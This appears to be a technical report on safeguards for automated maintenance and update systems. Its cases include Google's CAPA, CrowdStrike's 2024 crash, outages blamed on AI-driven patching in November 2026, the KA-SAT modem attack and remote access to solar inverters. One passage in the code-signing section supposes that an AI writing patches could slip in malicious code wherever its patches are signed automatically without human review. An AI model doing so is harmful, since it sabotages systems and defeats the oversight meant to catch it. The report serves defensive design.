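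CAPA has already stopped an error like the one in 2019. A bug changed the intended design of every cluster network in the world, and the automation, which compares the intended design with the real one, started a huge number of operations to reconfigure all the switches. CAPA let a few through at the permitted rate and alerted staff to the growing backlog. Those few caused no congestion because CAPA had first drained traffic from the equipment.

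Liu and colleagues judged that at least one of CAPA's mechanisms had helped or would have helped in 84% of the outages caused by maintenance and other management operations between 2018 and 2022. Rate limits, together with monitoring and automatic stopping, applied to 74% of the outages, and protected capacity applied to 47%. Relative to the size of the network, the number of serious incidents fell by 73% over the period and their total duration fell by 82%. The baseline year is 2018, so the 2019 outage does not exaggerate these improvements.

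The improvement is large, but its cause is less certain. Google introduced CAPA piece by piece and had no comparable network without it to measure against, and its own engineers made the judgements about past outages. Rare events also dominate the record: the 2019 outage alone accounts for 73% of the total duration over five years. A few quiet years are therefore weak evidence that another outage of that size won't happen. The individual incidents are stronger evidence for CAPA, because it is clear what stopped the error in each.

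CAPA cannot prevent some failures. During one expansion, workers unplugged cables that were still carrying traffic, and no software could have stopped them. In another incident, a bug in the drain mechanism interrupted some traffic for seven minutes, though the rate limit kept the damage small. CAPA can also block legitimate work indefinitely unless a person steps in.

The hardest problem is recovery. CAPA may rely on storage systems that need the network, so a large enough outage could disable the only approved route for repairs. Google therefore keeps separate "breakglass" tools for emergencies. Because staff rarely use these tools, bugs may go unnoticed, so Google tests them at small scale. The tools also bypass the normal limits, which would make them valuable to an intruder.

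### Facebook's audit tool

In October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by an engineer at Meta, Facebook's parent company. The limit that failed in this case was a separate audit tool that should have stopped the command. Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, but the company declined to add anything to its original post, so nobody outside the company knows what the tool's bug was or exactly what it checked.

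Facebook seems to have lacked a second limit behind the audit tool. It mentions no cap, either at the routers or between them and the tool, on how much of the network could go out of service at once. A rule like Google's, which makes a drain wait when capacity runs short, would have left Facebook with a slower network instead of none, as long as the rule didn't share the audit tool's bug.

Facebook's systems also did the opposite of failing static. Its smaller facilities hold the servers that translate web names into numerical addresses. These servers stop advertising themselves to the internet when they cannot reach the data centres, which is treated as a sign that their own connection is bad. This works well when one facility has a fault. When the whole internal network vanished, every facility withdrew, although the servers were still running, because each could check only its own connection.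 Ferguson and colleagues say this is why failing static is easier for a central controller, which can detect that many devices have gone silent together, than for a set of independent devices.

Restoring the network was also risky because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook's staff had practised for this by taking whole regions offline, although they had never practised losing the entire internal network. They brought services back gradually.

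### Amazon's conflicting updates

Amazon's DynamoDB database lost its address in October 2025 because a slow copy of an update program overwrote newer records with older ones, which another copy then deleted. The records came from a planning program that regularly produced a new list of the equipment that should receive customers' traffic. AWS ran three copies of the update program in separate locations so that updates would continue if one failed.

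The check that failed was inside the sender, and its result was out of date by the time the slow copy wrote the records. The system holding the records needed to make its own check at the moment of writing and refuse any plan older than the current one. The update mechanism ensured that each address received one complete plan, even when two copies wrote at once, but not that the plan was the latest. A rule against deleting a plan in force, or one against leaving a major service with an empty record, could also have prevented the outage. A rate limit would not have helped, because a single overwrite and a single deletion caused all the damage.

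The automation could not undo its mistake because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state in which none of the three copies could apply a new one. Engineers had to repair the records by hand. They found the cause after 50 minutes and had restored some of their internal tools by 1:15 a.m., more than an hour before they restored the last of the address records.

AWS disabled this automation worldwide and promised to fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning it back on. It did not say whether those protections would be in the programs that send the updates or at the records themselves. If they are all in the sending programs, another unforeseen delay might make them fail too.

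Amazon divides its cloud into regions partly to contain such failures. This mostly worked, since customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them. But for about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data analysis service, could not run queries in any region, because Redshift relied on a login service in the failed region. Google's scheduler had also been an overlooked link between regions.

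### A similar failure that stayed in one data centre

Meta later had a failure very like Google's, with far less damage. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Meta's scheduler, the software that starts and stops programs across its servers. The faulty version began stopping programs that should have kept running. One of these programs stored the scheduler's own records, so the scheduler failed too, and engineers could not use it to restore the previous version.

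Meta releases every change in stages, and the new version had reached only one data centre. Staff sent users' traffic to the others, and most users saw only a short interruption. Engineers restarted the scheduler using emergency tools that can start a program without it, and ran a copy with the faulty feature turned off. Meta now makes its engineers practise with these tools, because real emergencies are too rare to keep the engineers familiar with them.

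Releasing software in stages limits the damage from a fault without relying on the scheduler to behave correctly. It works best against faults that appear quickly, as many do in faulty software updates. It might not have protected Google in 2019, because the bug caused damage only during a rare type of maintenance event, and the faulty version may be running everywhere by the time such an event occurs.

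## Automatic software updates: CrowdStrike in 2024 and the outages of November 2026

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running its software, and more than 8 million Windows machines crashed and failed to restart. Airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services lost systems they depended on. Channel Dive, a trade news site, puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

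An automatic update service is a maintenance system with very wide authority. It can change software on millions of computers within minutes, usually without approval from the people who use or run them. Google's maintenance program stopped software at several of the company's own sites in 2019, but an update service, like a manufacturer's remote link to a solar inverter, can change equipment that other people own.

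### The missing twenty-first value

CrowdStrike's product runs a program called a sensor on each computer to detect attacks. The company updates the sensor's code by releasing new versions. Between versions, it sends small files of patterns that let the sensor recognise new kinds of attack without new code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the code and the patterns.

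In February 2024 the company released a sensor version that could inspect the messages Windows programs exchange. A definitions file listed 21 values that a pattern could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mistake had no effect at first because, in testing and in the first several releases, every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never had to read the missing one.

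On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st place. A separate program, the Content Validator, approved them because it was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The sensor then tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, reached invalid memory, and crashed Windows.

The separate validator missed the error because it was built on the same false assumption as the file it was checking. A simpler check in the sensor, comparing the requested position with the length of the list, would have prevented the crash even though the validator had missed the error. CrowdStrike added that check on 25 July.

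### Why the file went to everyone at once

CrowdStrike put each new version of the sensor through extensive internal tests and then Microsoft's certification for drivers, the programs that work most closely with the operating system. It released new versions in stages, and customers could hold them back. But it sent pattern files, which it classed as "configuration data", to all customers at once. The certification tests covered only the pattern files in use at the time.

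The distinction between code and data, though real, was a poor guide to the risk. The sensor acted on the patterns with the highest privileges on the machine, so a bad pattern could do as much damage as bad code. Pattern files exist because a new attack may spread faster than a company can test and certify a new program.

### Repair by hand

CrowdStrike replaced the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. Most machines that had already crashed could not download the replacement because the faulty file crashed them again early in start-up. The sensor loads at that stage so that malware cannot start first.

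Technicians had to start such a machine in a restricted mode, delete the file and restart. Many machines had encrypted disks, which also required a recovery key specific to each machine. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8 million machines would take 2 million hours, or about a thousand working years. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of the sensors were online again.

The usual remedy for a bad update is rollback, returning to the last version that worked. A central server can roll back a machine only if the machine still runs well enough to receive the instruction. A more robust design keeps the previous file on the machine and restores it automatically after, say, two failed starts. Microsoft has since introduced quick machine recovery, in which a computer that cannot start loads a small separate system, connects to the internet and downloads a fix. This would probably have avoided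 many of the visits in 2024, but it also needs its own limits because it is another update channel.

### Releasing an update in stages

CrowdStrike now releases pattern files in stages, first to a small test group and then to successively larger groups of customers' machines. After each stage, the company waits and collects data, and it withdraws the file if crashes or false alarms increase. Microsoft requires similar practices from security companies in its partner programme, according to BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access*.

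Suppose a company releases an update to 1% of a million machines, extends it to 10% after four hours, and extends it to all of them after another four. A faulty update disables every machine as soon as it arrives, and each repair takes 15 minutes.

| Time until the company halts the release | Machines disabled | Hours of repair work |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 100,000 | 25,000 |
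| Over 8 hours | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

Halting the update just before the four-hour mark, rather than just after it, prevents 90,000 failures. The wait therefore needs to be comfortably longer than the time it takes to notice a fault. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to replace its faulty file in 2024. If it had started with 1% of machines and waited two hours before updating the rest, roughly 80,000 would have crashed.

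Releases should halt automatically when they go wrong, because the staff who could stop them may be asleep. The program that halts them has to count machines that stop responding as well as error reports, since a computer that crashes during start-up can't report anything.

Staging does not catch every fault. If an update disables only one machine in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 machines in the first stage will fail. A first stage made up of office laptops may not show how an update will affect hospital servers. Staging can also miss faults that appear late, like Google's in 2019. A staged release would have caught CrowdStrike's pattern file in July, but staging the new sensor in February would not have exposed the missing value, because no pattern used it yet.

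CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over where and when pattern files arrive. A hospital can keep half its computers a day behind the rest, so that one bad file cannot disable all of them. The benefit shrinks if most customers delay their updates, because a bad file then still reaches most of them at the same time, just later. An intruder who controls CrowdStrike's servers could ignore the delay unless the customer's own equipment enforces it.

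### What a signature proves

Code signing protects an update against forgery. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. The receiving machine computes the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature with the publisher's public key. Changing even one character of the file makes the check fail.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed this exact file, but the file may still be faulty or harmful. The file that crashed 8 million computers came from CrowdStrike, so checking its origin would not have stopped it. In *Tech Analysis*, CrowdStrike argues that attackers could not have used the bug to run their own code or gain privileges. That is some reassurance about attacks, but the crashes did not involve an attacker.

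Signing also fails if an intruder alters the software before the company signs it. In 2020 attackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds's network management software while the company was building it, and SolarWinds then signed and distributed the result. An AI that writes patches would have the same opportunity at any company that signs the AI's patches automatically. Keeping the signing key away from the AI helps only if whoever holds the key examines each patch before signing it.

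Signatures also complicate rollback, because an old version with a known security flaw still has a valid signature. An attacker who can get a machine to reinstall it brings the flaw back. Many devices therefore refuse to install anything older than a set minimum version, which has to be old enough to leave operators a safe version to roll back to.

### Taking security software out of the kernel

CrowdStrike's sensor ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has complete control of the machine. When an ordinary program reads invalid memory, Windows closes that program, but when kernel code does so, Windows stops the whole computer. Had the sensor run entirely outside the kernel, the same bug would probably have crashed only the sensor, leaving the computer working but without that protection.

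Security companies have good reasons to want kernel access. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows specialist, told Channel Dive that a kernel driver can stop a malicious program before it does anything, while software outside the kernel is notified only after the program has started. Jeff Tang, a consultant, pointed out that security software outside the kernel has no more power than the malware it is meant to stop, so the malware can try to shut it down. Moving security software out of the kernel would make accidents less harmful but could make intrusions easier, unless Windows provides another protection against tampering.

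Microsoft began discussing the change with security companies in September 2024. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Microsoft, 2025) described continuing work with these companies on the Windows features they would need. RCPmag (2025) reported that Microsoft would open a private preview to partners, including CrowdStrike, in July 2025 so that they could start building products that run outside the kernel.

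Progress since then seems to have been slow. An undated Channel Dive report describes the project as still in its early stages, with security companies listing the functions they need and no date set for releasing the new interfaces publicly. Tony Anscombe of ESET, one of the companies involved, expected some security software to stay in the kernel. In mid-2026 Microsoft still listed the move out of the kernel among the initiative's measures. There is no sign that it had finished by late 2026, so staged release remains the main protection against another failure like CrowdStrike's.

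### The outages of November 2026

Several large American systems failed within a week in November 2026, and many people suspected a common cause. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said officials had ruled out cyberattacks. The causes of the Microsoft and aviation outages are fairly well established, but those of the banking outages are much less so.

Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November 2026 and was down for nearly a day. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden Windows defect made the email service's gateway servers stop responding under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. As servers failed, the system automatically redistributed their traffic. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software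 Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that maintenance had cut capacity by 14% and that more than 80% of the affected gateways failed.

Losing 14% of capacity raises the load on the remaining servers by about 16%. Microsoft considered the combined conditions normal, so a rule that blocked maintenance when capacity ran short would probably have allowed this maintenance. An ordinary staged release also would probably not have revealed the defect, which had been dormant since a July update and affected only a configuration that the email service used.

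The aviation outage came the next day, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, counts over 12,000 cancellations. The outage began when a technician installed a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a switch from copper lines to optical fibre. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports FAA head Bryan Bedford's testimony to Congress. A first attempt on 21 October had failed. On 13 November the router again could not configure itself, because of a fault in the fibre line, but the technician "forced it through". A flood of messages then spread over a backup copper line and disrupted radar and communications at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic.

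The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Both accounts may be right, since a bad line could have triggered behaviour that the older equipment couldn't handle. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) notes that Bedford called the installation only the preliminary root cause. Neither account involves a security patch or AI.

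Technicians had installed the same devices at least 68 times without trouble, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026), but even 68 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 4%. A router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also malfunctioned, which might have been a reason to pause. L3Harris has asked the manufacturer to change the new router's software. A cap on how many messages the rest of the network accepts from one device would be a useful second safeguard.

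On Monday 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble using their accounts. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) reported in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* that the bank blamed a software bug in a hardware system on its own premises and said other banks were affected only in transactions with Chase. The next day, a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) failed, for reasons the agency did not specify.

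The claim that patches for flaws found by AI caused some of these failures first appeared in the *Washington Sun*, which cited three unnamed people. According to Stanciuc (2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*), they said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, then linked botched patches to the NSA and banking outages in a comment to Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Crosscheck rated the story misleading in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), arguing that official explanations contradicted it.

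That objection is strong for the FAA but weak for JPMorgan, because a "software bug" could easily have arrived in a patch or been exposed by one. Six days after Crosscheck's verdict, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said publicly that real-time patching in response to AI was causing the recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). His statement makes it likely that such patches caused some of the banks' failures, but it does not identify the patches or show whether the banks had skipped tests or stages that would have caught the faults. The evidence for the NSA is still second-hand.

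### Fast patches and careful patches

AI has greatly increased the number of patches. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures that Stanciuc cites. If one fix in 1,000 breaks something important, and the fixes are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in a month rises from 16% to 75%. Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

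Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test updates fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws while testing continues. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. Until then, human approval may not help much. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, said that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect.

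In the same example of a million machines, the choice of how long to wait between stages depends on the attackers. With four-hour waits, the average machine gets the patch 7.6 hours after its release, compared with 45.4 hours for 24-hour waits. Suppose one patch in 100 disables every machine it reaches, and the company takes six hours to notice.

| Average losses per patch | 4-hour waits | 24-hour waits |
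|---|---|---|
| Machines disabled by faulty patches | 1,000 | 100 |
| Machines compromised, if attackers take 1 in 10,000 unpatched machines an hour | 756 | 4,536 |
| Machines compromised, if they take 1 in 100,000 an hour | 76 | 454 |

The faster schedule loses fewer machines than the slower one under heavy attack (1,756 against 4,636) but more under light attack (1,076 against 554). The two lose the same number when attackers compromise about one in 42,000 unpatched machines each hour. This comparison treats a crashed machine and a compromised one as equally bad, which favors the slower schedule if intruders can steal data or spread further.

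Faster detection eases the conflict. A company that notices faults within 30 minutes needs to wait only an hour between stages. The average machine then gets its patch after 1.9 hours, and a faulty patch still disables only the first 10,000 machines. Total losses under heavy attack fall to about 289 machines per patch. Improving monitoring therefore seems more useful than arguing over how long to wait, although it does little against defects that stay dormant for months.

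Companies can also set short waits for patches that fix flaws attackers are already exploiting, and longer waits for the rest. A waterworks that has to wait for a planned outage before patching a pump controller can disconnect the controller from outside networks in the meantime, though this prevents remote repair.

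## Remote maintenance by manufacturers: satellite modems and solar inverters

In early 2022, homes and businesses across Europe connected to the internet through a satellite called KA-SAT, using modems that the network's operators maintained remotely. On 24 February, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders got into the maintenance system and disabled tens of thousands of modems by sending commands the modems were built to accept. Manufacturers of solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses, have similar access to a huge number of devices. Chinese companies make most of these inverters, and several governments now restrict either the equipment or remote access to it.

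### Valid commands on the KA-SAT network

The American company Viasat owned the satellite, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of Eutelsat, still ran the ground network. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes two overlapping attacks. At about 03:02 UTC, a flood of malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine began forcing other modems offline. Staff were still fighting it at about 04:15. Over the next 45 minutes, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network.

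Management commands, not the flood, caused that larger loss. Intruders had entered through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that manages the modems, and sent the commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' permanent memory that they needed to connect.

Viasat calls the commands "legitimate", meaning that they were genuine management commands. Maintenance sometimes requires rewriting a device's memory, so a modem that rejected all commands to do so would be hard to repair. A modem can check that a command has the right form and comes from the management network, but neither check shows whether anybody planned the work. Rewriting one modem looks like a repair, so a system can recognize an attack on tens of thousands at once only if it counts commands across the whole network, as Google's now does for its switches.

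A cap on how many modems could be worked on each hour might have limited the damage. With a cap of 500 an hour, the attackers could have disabled fewer than 400 modems in those 45 minutes. The cap would have had to be somewhere that an intruder in the management network could not change it. Stricter checks on software updates would probably not have helped, because Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had used the normal update process.

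The attack stayed within a single consumer section of the network, and the government and mobile customers whom Viasat managed directly kept their service.

A factory reset could restore a disabled modem, but the commands had cut the connection that a remote repair would have used. Some modems received a fix over the air, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements for others by the end of March.

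The outage also cut the German company Enercon off from thousands of its wind turbines, according to a Reuters report cited in iiab.live's *Viasat hack*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The turbines kept generating because each has its own controller, but Enercon could no longer monitor or reset them remotely. SEIA's *Cybersecurity Priorities for America's Solar & Storage Industry* reports a similar case from 2019, when an attacker made a firewall restart repeatedly and the American power producer sPower could not monitor its sites, though they kept producing power.

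A power plant can usually do without its maintenance link for a while. An intruder who takes over the link and can send commands through it is a much bigger problem than losing the link.

### How many inverters make a power station

No solar panel can supply the grid without an inverter, and most modern inverters connect to the internet. According to the European Solar Manufacturing Council's *Proposals for the EU energy security on supply of PV inverters* (2024), someone with remote access can shut an inverter down, charge or discharge its battery, change how it responds to the grid's frequency, or limit how much power it exports. The council represents companies that would gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors. But its head, Christoph Podewils, told Abnett, Twidale and Chestney, in *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*, that every manufacturer,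 including the European ones, has this access and needs it for tasks such as firmware updates.

A manufacturer's servers can reach all of its inverters at once, which is a danger to the grid even though a single household inverter hardly affects it. The table assumes a fairly sunny hour, in which panels produce 60% of their rated power, and a large power station that produces 1 gigawatt (GW).

| Size of each inverter | Number that must stop to remove 1 GW | Number that must stop to remove 3 GW |
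|---|---|---|
| 10 kW (a house) | 167,000 | 500,000 |
| 100 kW (a large commercial roof) | 16,700 | 50,000 |
| 4 MW (a solar park) | 417 | 1,250 |

Grid operators in continental Europe keep enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3 GW. PV Tech's *European solar cybersecurity needs superior implementation, says SolarPower Europe* cites simulations in which an attack on 3 GW of inverters had significant effects on the grid. ESMC put the dangerous amount at 4 GW in 2024, but in DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026), Podewils put it at roughly 10 GW. The true figure must depend on the time of day and how heavily loaded the lines are. Even 10 GW is less than 5% of the 220 GW or more that DW attributes to Chinese manufacturers in Europe.

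Delaying remote commands would make them much less dangerous. If every inverter waited a random time, up to an hour, before carrying out a remote shutdown, a 3 GW loss would be spread out at about 50 MW a minute, which other power stations could probably make up. A wall switch could still stop the inverter immediately in a fire. But the delay would be part of the firmware, which the manufacturer can replace, so firmware updates would need a separate limit.

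The risk comes from outsiders as well as manufacturers, since anyone who breaks into a manufacturer's servers gets the same access. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* reported flaws in management platforms run by the Chinese companies Solarman and Deye. These platforms covered about 195 GW of solar power worldwide. A Danish report described in Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026) found small private installations particularly exposed.

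### The Deye shutdowns and the undocumented radios

In November 2024, some American homeowners found that their inverters, made by Deye, had stopped working and were showing an error message. Sol-Ark, an American brand, sells inverters built on Deye's technology. EG4 Electronics (2024), a rival, noted that the messages mentioned exclusivity agreements, which suggests a commercial dispute over who could sell Deye's products in the United States.

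The companies' accounts are hard to reconcile. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reported that Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered the owners replacements at a reduced price. It also reported that only Deye inverters without an internet connection would keep working. In heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said that "a few inverters", all in the United States, had shown a pop-up message, and that it had not remotely controlled or affected the devices. Both versions could be literally true if the firmware already contained a rule to lock inverters sold outside their permitted market. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, but in either case the owners had no say in whether their equipment would run.

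In May 2025, Reuters, in a story reprinted by the US military journal The Watch, cited two unnamed people who said that American experts had taken Chinese inverters apart and found communication devices not listed in the product documents. One of them said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers had also contained such devices, including cellular radios. Utilities usually put a firewall between their inverters and the manufacturer, but a cellular radio would bypass it.

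The sources would not name the manufacturers or give the number of devices, and Reuters could not find out how many products the experts had examined. The US Department of Energy replied that the functions "may not have malicious intent" but that buyers needed to know about them. Huawei, the largest inverter manufacturer, declined to comment. The security specialist Bruce Schneier called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025). That seems fair, since a manufacturer might fit the same radio module to every model and document it badly. DW found no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

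Still, anyone designing a limit has to allow for such parts. A firewall can fully enforce the limit only if all traffic passes through it, and checking that means opening up a sample of the equipment.

### Lithuania restricts the access, not the equipment

Lithuania considered banning Chinese equipment from solar and wind farms but dropped the idea, partly because the equipment is cheap and already widespread. In November 2024 its parliament voted 79 to 1, with six abstentions, for a narrower law (LRT, 2024).

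Lithuania's law covers solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kilowatts. It bars entities from countries that Lithuania's security strategy lists as threats, including China, from having access that lets them remotely change a site's power or turn it on or off (Vaičiūnas, *Lithuanian Parliament bans remote access of companies from China*). Grid operators must refuse to connect a site that doesn't comply. The rules have applied to new sites since May 2025 and to existing ones since May 2026.

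Owners can still buy and install Chinese inverters. According to pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar*, Lithuania's law applies only to a manufacturer's remote access for updates, maintenance or configuration "without involving a third party". China similarly allows no remote control of devices in its power grid, according to PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks*.

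Refusing a connection works well for new sites but does nothing about sites already running. In June 2026, *Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures* (2026) reported that operators had also gained the power to disconnect running sites. The Lithuanian government's *Lietuvos Respublikos elektros energetikos įstatymo Nr. VIII-1881* (2026), a draft amendment from the same month, sets out a gentler procedure. The grid operator would report specific shortcomings to the energy regulator, which would send the site's owner a binding order.

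Lithuania's 100-kilowatt threshold may exempt up to 2,000 megawatts of solar capacity from the law. SMM's *Lithuania's Solar Capacity Surpasses 3 GW, Storage Integration Key* (2026) reports that 170,000 households and businesses that generate their own power produced 70% of the country's solar electricity. If they also own about 70% of its 3,040 megawatts of solar capacity, their installations average 12.5 kilowatts, well below the threshold. Inspecting 170,000 sites is hardly practical, so limits for small inverters would have to be built in at the factory or applied on the manufacturer's servers.

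### Funding bans and vendor-access rules

In April 2026 the European Commission adopted interim guidance that bars EU money from projects using inverters from countries it considers high-risk. S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) gives the starting dates as November 2026 for projects connected to the grid and April 2027 for the rest. CMS's *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters* adds that the guidance covers the converters in large batteries, and suppliers ultimately owned by companies in those countries. Projects already under way could get an exemption if their backers notified the Commission by 1 May.

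The Commission kept its November deadline although investors and the renewable energy industry had asked for more time, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). A wider ban was still under discussion at the end of November. *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) reported that an expert group had recommended in October that restrictions cover every part of the solar market, including small plug-in balcony systems.

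The guidance does not apply to inverters already installed, and it does not reduce anyone's maintenance authority. A Chinese inverter is ineligible for the funding even if its owner has completely blocked the manufacturer's access, while a European one qualifies even with a remote link that can switch it off, as long as the project meets the EU's general security rules. This makes sense if the only worry is an order from Beijing, but it gives much less protection against an intruder in a European manufacturer's systems or a faulty update from that manufacturer.

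The United States has gone further on equipment. SunSpec, an industry alliance, says the Federal Communications Commission has added foreign-produced inverters to its list of products that pose a security risk. An inverter generally counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States with at least 65% domestic components by cost, so the list includes German models as well as Chinese ones.

Older North American rules govern remote access whatever the vendor's nationality. NERC, which sets mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, has a standard called CIP-005 for the more important control systems. It requires people connecting from outside to go through an intermediate computer, use encryption and prove their identity in at least two ways. The operator must also be able to see which vendor sessions are active and cut them off.

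A second standard, CIP-003-9, extended some of these requirements to less important sites in April 2026. Operators there must have ways to identify and disable vendors' remote access and to detect malicious traffic in it, but they do not need the intermediate computer. A power plant generally falls under the stricter standard only if it has at least 1,500 megawatts at one location, so nearly all solar farms come under the weaker one. Rooftop systems come under neither. The standards do not require anyone to approve each session in advance.

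### A brokered session, step by step

The Lithuanian law allows maintenance that involves a third party, so a manufacturer can still help with repairs through a brokered session, in which someone else controls the connection. For example, if an inverter at a 5-megawatt solar farm stops with a fault code, the manufacturer's engineer abroad could use a brokered session to read its log and correct one setting.

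1. The engineer requests access, naming the inverter, the fault, the planned change and the time needed.
2. An employee of the farm's operator confirms that the inverter really has that fault, checks the engineer's identity through a known contact, and approves one hour of access to that inverter only.
3. The engineer logs in to an intermediary computer that the operator or a trusted contractor controls. The intermediary makes its own connection to the inverter, so the engineer's computer never joins the farm's network. It blocks access to every other device and, if the operator has set it up well, every command except those the repair needs.
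4. The intermediary records the commands and the screen. The employee watches and can end the session at any moment.
5. When the hour is up, the intermediary closes the connection and cancels the login, whether or not the engineer has finished. The employee compares the inverter's settings with a saved copy and investigates any difference that nobody approved.

With an arrangement like this on KA-SAT, a stolen login would have opened one modem for an hour instead of a whole section of the network. But the intruders got in through a remote-access device, and an intermediary is a remote-access device too. If one contractor brokers sessions for 500 solar farms, a flaw in its intermediary may expose all 500. The contractor needs separate credentials for each farm, and each farm needs its own way to disconnect the contractor.

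A session also can't protect against a harmful change that falls within the approved work. The employee may see the engineer enter a new voltage limit without knowing that it will make the inverter trip on the next hot afternoon. Firmware is even harder to check, because nobody can judge a new version by watching it load, and a hidden fault or a deliberately delayed change takes effect long after the session has closed. A staged release helps with faults that show up early, while the recording mostly helps to find the cause afterwards.

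Any connection that bypasses the intermediary is a bigger weakness. Many inverters report to the manufacturer's servers all day and can receive commands over the same link, so a solar farm that routes repair sessions through the intermediary but leaves that link open has restricted very little. A one-way data diode would block those commands, but remote repair would then need a separate route. An undocumented cellular radio would bypass both the intermediary and the diode.

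### Costs and delays

Waiting for approval costs a solar farm little. If a 5-megawatt farm is completely down in full sun, a two-hour delay loses at most 10 megawatt-hours, worth €500 at €50 per megawatt-hour. Waiting two summer days for a technician might lose 60 megawatt-hours, or €3,000. These losses are small enough that the owner can reasonably require approval every time. A hospital's backup battery might need a faster procedure.

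Replacing equipment costs more. The Lithuanian Business Confederation, LVK (2024), opposed the law before its adoption and estimated that making existing sites comply would cost about €100,000 per megawatt. It assumed that owners could not change the software on Chinese inverters and would have to remove them, often while still under warranty. For new projects, IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) puts the extra cost of a non-Chinese inverter at about €12,000 per megawatt for large solar parks, just under 2% of the total cost. If both figures are right, replacing inverters later costs about eight times as much as choosing different ones at the start.

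But LVK's figure looks high. It is about four times the average price of the inverters, and a site that only needs to block the manufacturer's access and hire a local intermediary should pay less. LVK also argued that existing sites would make up a very small part of Lithuania's capacity by 2030, but by its own numbers they would be about 24% of the planned solar and wind capacity.

The IEA estimates that a ban would add 3–4% to the cost of small installations with ordinary inverters, but around 20% to those with hybrid inverters (which also manage a battery) or microinverters (one for each panel or so). *EU curbs on Chinese components risk halting renewables rollout in poorer countries* reports warnings from companies and investors that projects relying on public money could stop altogether. The head of the Czech Solar Association, which counts Huawei as a member, told Abnett and colleagues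 to expect at least two-thirds fewer installations over the next few years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts a much smaller cut for central and eastern Europe, of at least 5% through 2030, according to Energy Global's *EU inverter restrictions could cut forecast CEE solar and storage installations*.

The argument about repairs is stronger than the one about prices. Abnett and colleagues note that Chinese manufacturers have built service networks across central and eastern Europe, often with support in local languages, which some European rivals lack. If a ban drove those networks out, owners of the region's existing Chinese inverters could wait longer for parts and advice. Restricting remote control while letting local technicians keep working avoids most of these delays, provided someone outside the manufacturer knows the equipment well enough to supervise the work.

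## AI control of cooling and chemical plants within fixed limits

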